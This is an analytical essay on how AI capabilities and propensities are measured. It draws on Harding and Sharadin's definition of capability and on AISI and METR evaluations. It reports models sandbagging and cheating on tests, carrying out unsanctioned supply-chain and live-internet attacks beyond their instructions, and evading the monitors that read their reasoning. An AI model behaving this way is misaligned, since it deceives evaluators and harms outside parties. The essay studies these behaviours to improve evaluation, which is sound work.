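### Succeeding when the model tries

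Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to machine-learning models. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". They take no position on whether models are agents, and their definition of trying doesn't depend on the answer.

A tester first has to decide what counts as doing the task. To test addition of two-digit numbers, she might give the model pairs of them and count an answer as correct if it equals their sum. She also has to separate the model from the conditions of the test. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function produced by training, and treat everything around it, such as the wording of the prompt or a filter on its outputs, as background conditions. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, just as an expert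 on Chinese vases may miss a forgery in bad light.

On the simplest account, a model can do a task if it does it reliably under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners reason this way, but they argue that this account counts too much as ability. Their example is Kevin, who separates genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen all the vases before with their labels, or he may be picking out the most worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with them. GPT-4 had memorised much of a data set that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

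Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition:

> A model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that it is aimed at the task.

They use "trying" as shorthand for the if-clause, and propose a behavioural test for it. The output should change when we change the task, and stay the same when we change only the wording. A model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer if we replace 23 with 24, but not if we replace "+" with "plus". If the prompt had begun with "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model would still answer 57 after the change to 24, so it wouldn't have been trying to add, even though its first answer was right. This resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention, which also involves changing the situation and seeing whether the system responds.

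The test leads to a procedure for measuring capabilities:

1. Choose many queries and several sets of background conditions.
2. Run the model on every query under each set of conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that fail the test for trying.
4. Conclude that the model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and competently carries out 9 of the other 10. Its ordinary score is 9%, but its score on the requests it attempts is 90%. The 9% score better predicts what users will see, while the 90% score better measures what the model can do. However, the 90% score is based on only ten attempts, and Harding and Sharadin warn against firm conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

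Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain what training does. Developers often adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, which makes harmful outputs much rarer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often the model tries to produce them, and barely changes how often it succeeds when it tries. Worked examples in a prompt can also get a model to try the intended task, whereas step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying. They suggest measuring a model's propensity to try and reporting it separately.

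### Failing on purpose

A model that underperforms deliberately can pass the behavioural test for trying. Suppose a model can add but always gives an answer one too high. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so the procedure counts them all as failed attempts and leads evaluators to conclude that the model can't add.

Harding and Sharadin's definition handles this case better than their test does. The explanation "it adds the numbers and then adds one" predicts every answer, so it is better than "it is trying to add". But the tester has to think of this explanation, and a model that imitated a weaker model's scattered mistakes would leave no such pattern. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to examine a model's internal workings.

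In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team prepares models that hide an ability and another team tries to identify them. The organisers know which models are hiding an ability, so they can check each method's results, which nobody can do with an ordinary model. A method that works in the game may still miss a model that learned to hold back in some other way.

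Transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, may also contain evidence that the score leaves out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts capability by comparing transcripts in pairs, for use when tests have become too easy for scores to separate the best models. The researchers removed the first, middle or last third of every transcript to see how much worse the predictions became, and found that useful evidence was spread throughout. In some subject areas, the model's reasoning and tool use carried some of this evidence, but its messages did not. A sandbagging model may work out the right answer in its reasoning and then give a wrong one, so the reasoning is the obvious place to look for sandbagging, although a model that is good at hiding an ability may keep it out of its reasoning too.

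### How this differs from strategic ability

| | Strategic ability, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ | Harding and Sharadin's capability |
|---|---|---|
| What has to exist | a strategy that works | conditions under which trying works |
| How often it has to work | always | reliably |
| What other agents do | anything open to them | whatever the chosen conditions specify |
| Role of trying | none | part of the definition |

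Capability and strategic ability can each occur without the other. In the release example, a can't force a release, so it lacks the strategic ability. But if a tester includes "the operator approves everything" among the background conditions, a gets the data out whenever it tries, so it has the capability. Safety cases use a similar notion of capability when they argue from inability.

As an example of the converse, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random, so it could produce any text. If a modeller lists every possible text as an action, then for each question the program has an action that answers it correctly, and basic ATL counts the program as able to do so. Harding and Sharadin say that it has almost no capabilities. The example resembles the safe with the unknown code, except that this program would still pick words at random even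 if someone told it the answer.

Perfectly effective training would be a problem for Harding and Sharadin's definition, as they admit. If a model never tried to produce hate speech under any prompt, we might want to say that it had lost the ability, but it could still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The same problem arises with Larry and the red sweets. Harding and Sharadin suggest that their account could also require the action to be practically available, measured by the probability the model assigns to outputs that would carry it out. The model would then lack the ability. An owner who worries that somebody will retrain the model has reason to prefer the original definition.

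### Attacks that testers asked for

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the testers explicitly directed the model to carry out the attack. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

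Three successes are good evidence that the model can complete the attack, because a run of 32 steps is unlikely to succeed by luck. They are weaker evidence about how often it would succeed. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with any success rate from about 7% to 65%.

The failed attempts are harder to interpret. AISI stopped each run after 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the part with ordinary office systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

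In mid-2026, AISI reported that raising the limits on computing changes a model's measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. A finding that a model "can't" do a task should therefore state how much computing the model was allowed. If a model succeeds after a little further training, Harding and Sharadin count this as only indirect evidence of the original model's ability, because they regard the retrained model as a different one.

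The newest result is much less ambiguous. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulated network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would defeat it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one further run cut short by an unrelated fault.

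Even these successes establish an ability only under the conditions of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. Nobody was defending the network, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out. The results therefore don't establish a strategic ability. But AISI regards them as a minimum, and says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

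### When the model cheats

METR measures ability by a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test or by using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depends heavily on how these runs are scored:

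| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range that the tasks measure reliably |

If cheating counts as success, the figure measures how well the model can pass the test, honestly or by cheating. Counting cheating as failure instead measures how well the model does honest work when it is free to cheat. That depends partly on its inclinations, because a model may cheat on a task it could have done honestly.

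We can treat these two scores as bounds on the model's ability when it follows the rules. The right estimate is 11.3 hours if every cheating run would have failed without the cheating, and over 270 hours if every one would have succeeded. The true value could be anywhere between, even before we allow for the uncertainty in each estimate.

Leaving out the cheating runs follows Harding and Sharadin's procedure of discarding outputs that aren't attempts at the task. It also led to the problem they warned about, leaving METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. As a result, the interval extends to more than a year.

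Changing the task may also not separate cheating from honest attempts. A model that copies a hidden answer will give a new answer when the task and hidden answer change, so it passes the behavioural test for trying. The tester would have to plant a wrong answer and see whether the model repeats it.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but METR says that this changed none of its conclusions. Cheating has also occurred with other models and other testers. In July 2026, AISI reported it in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

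### Attacks that nobody asked for

The Mythos Preview result shows what a model can do when told to attack, but not whether it would attack without being told. To measure that propensity, testers have to give a model the opportunity to attack and let it choose whether to do so.

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks target software that other software relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra, then unreleased, carried an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

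These percentages depend on skill as well as propensity, because a model completes an attack only if it attempts one and succeeds. Suppose two models each make an attempt in 40% of runs. If one succeeds in three attempts out of four and the other in one out of six, they complete attacks in 30% and about 7% of runs, although they are equally inclined to attack. GPT-5.5 could have completed no attacks because it held back or because it lacked the skill. AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity of other kinds from Astra, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain the difference. Counting attempts separately from completed attacks would make the comparison clearer.

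It can also be unclear whether an action was unrequested. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. It might then attack more freely because nothing is at stake, or behave better because somebody is watching, so we can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

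In another AISI evaluation, the targets were real rather than simulated. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs agents took unsanctioned actions against people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet, and that AISI identified this as a possible contributing cause. The agents had no authorisation to attack outsiders, but clearer instructions might have led to fewer of these actions.

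OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, the opposite of the order in AISI's tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an OpenAI simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, whereas AISI saw a completed attack in more than a quarter of runs.

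Both results could be correct. A propensity is relative to a range of situations, and AISI's simulations drew on earlier incidents in which models had misbehaved. A model can behave better than another across ordinary work but worse in a few situations that tend to elicit misbehavior. In OpenAI's simulation, for example, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials but fewer overall. OpenAI's figure may be the better guide for a company using Astra on routine tasks, but AISI's matters more if a single attack would be disastrous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

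Propensities can change quickly from one generation of models to the next. By December 2025, AISI had seen no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Its 2026 findings may reflect newer models, tests that give models more opportunities, or both.

Instructed tests are indirectly relevant to propensity. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning, largely in tests that instructed it to do so. This shows ability rather than inclination, but it means that when those monitors find no misbehavior, their result is weaker evidence that Astra isn't inclined to misbehave.

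METR draws a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehaviour was fairly open. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the problems, and says it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It says outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems, beyond the usual pre-release tests, to tell whether a model behaves well or just hides its misbehaviour better.

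### From tests to a formal model

Checking an ATL formula about a real system requires a concurrent game structure, part of which can be learned from the system's behaviour. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a method for agents that make sequences of decisions, though it was not designed for language models and does not use ATL. The method takes a list of the agent's capabilities and a vocabulary for describing states, and works out what must be true before the agent can use each capability and what may be true afterwards. It starts with every model that fits the vocabulary, queries the agent using a simulator, and removes the models that conflict with the answers, ideally until one is left. At first it learns only which results are possible, not how probable they are.

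For agent a, such a method might learn that *send* requires a pending request and can end with the data either out or in. These two outcomes form the cluster that Brown's definition assigns to the option. To apply ATL, we would also have to represent the operator's choice, which determines the result. The method relies on an initial list of capabilities, so it would miss any action left off that list, such as copying the data to the log.

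For an agent built on a language model, we could avoid predicting the model's behaviour. The structure would contain the permissions, the approval rule and every action that the agent's tools allow, and the language model could choose any of these actions at any time. If ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G not-p is true in this structure, the owner can rely on the operator without testing the language model's intentions.

The difficulty, again, is listing every action. AISI designed the Zero Energy network to have no route by which an attacker could take it over, but both Astra models found routes. A model checker working from AISI's description of the network could have missed them too.
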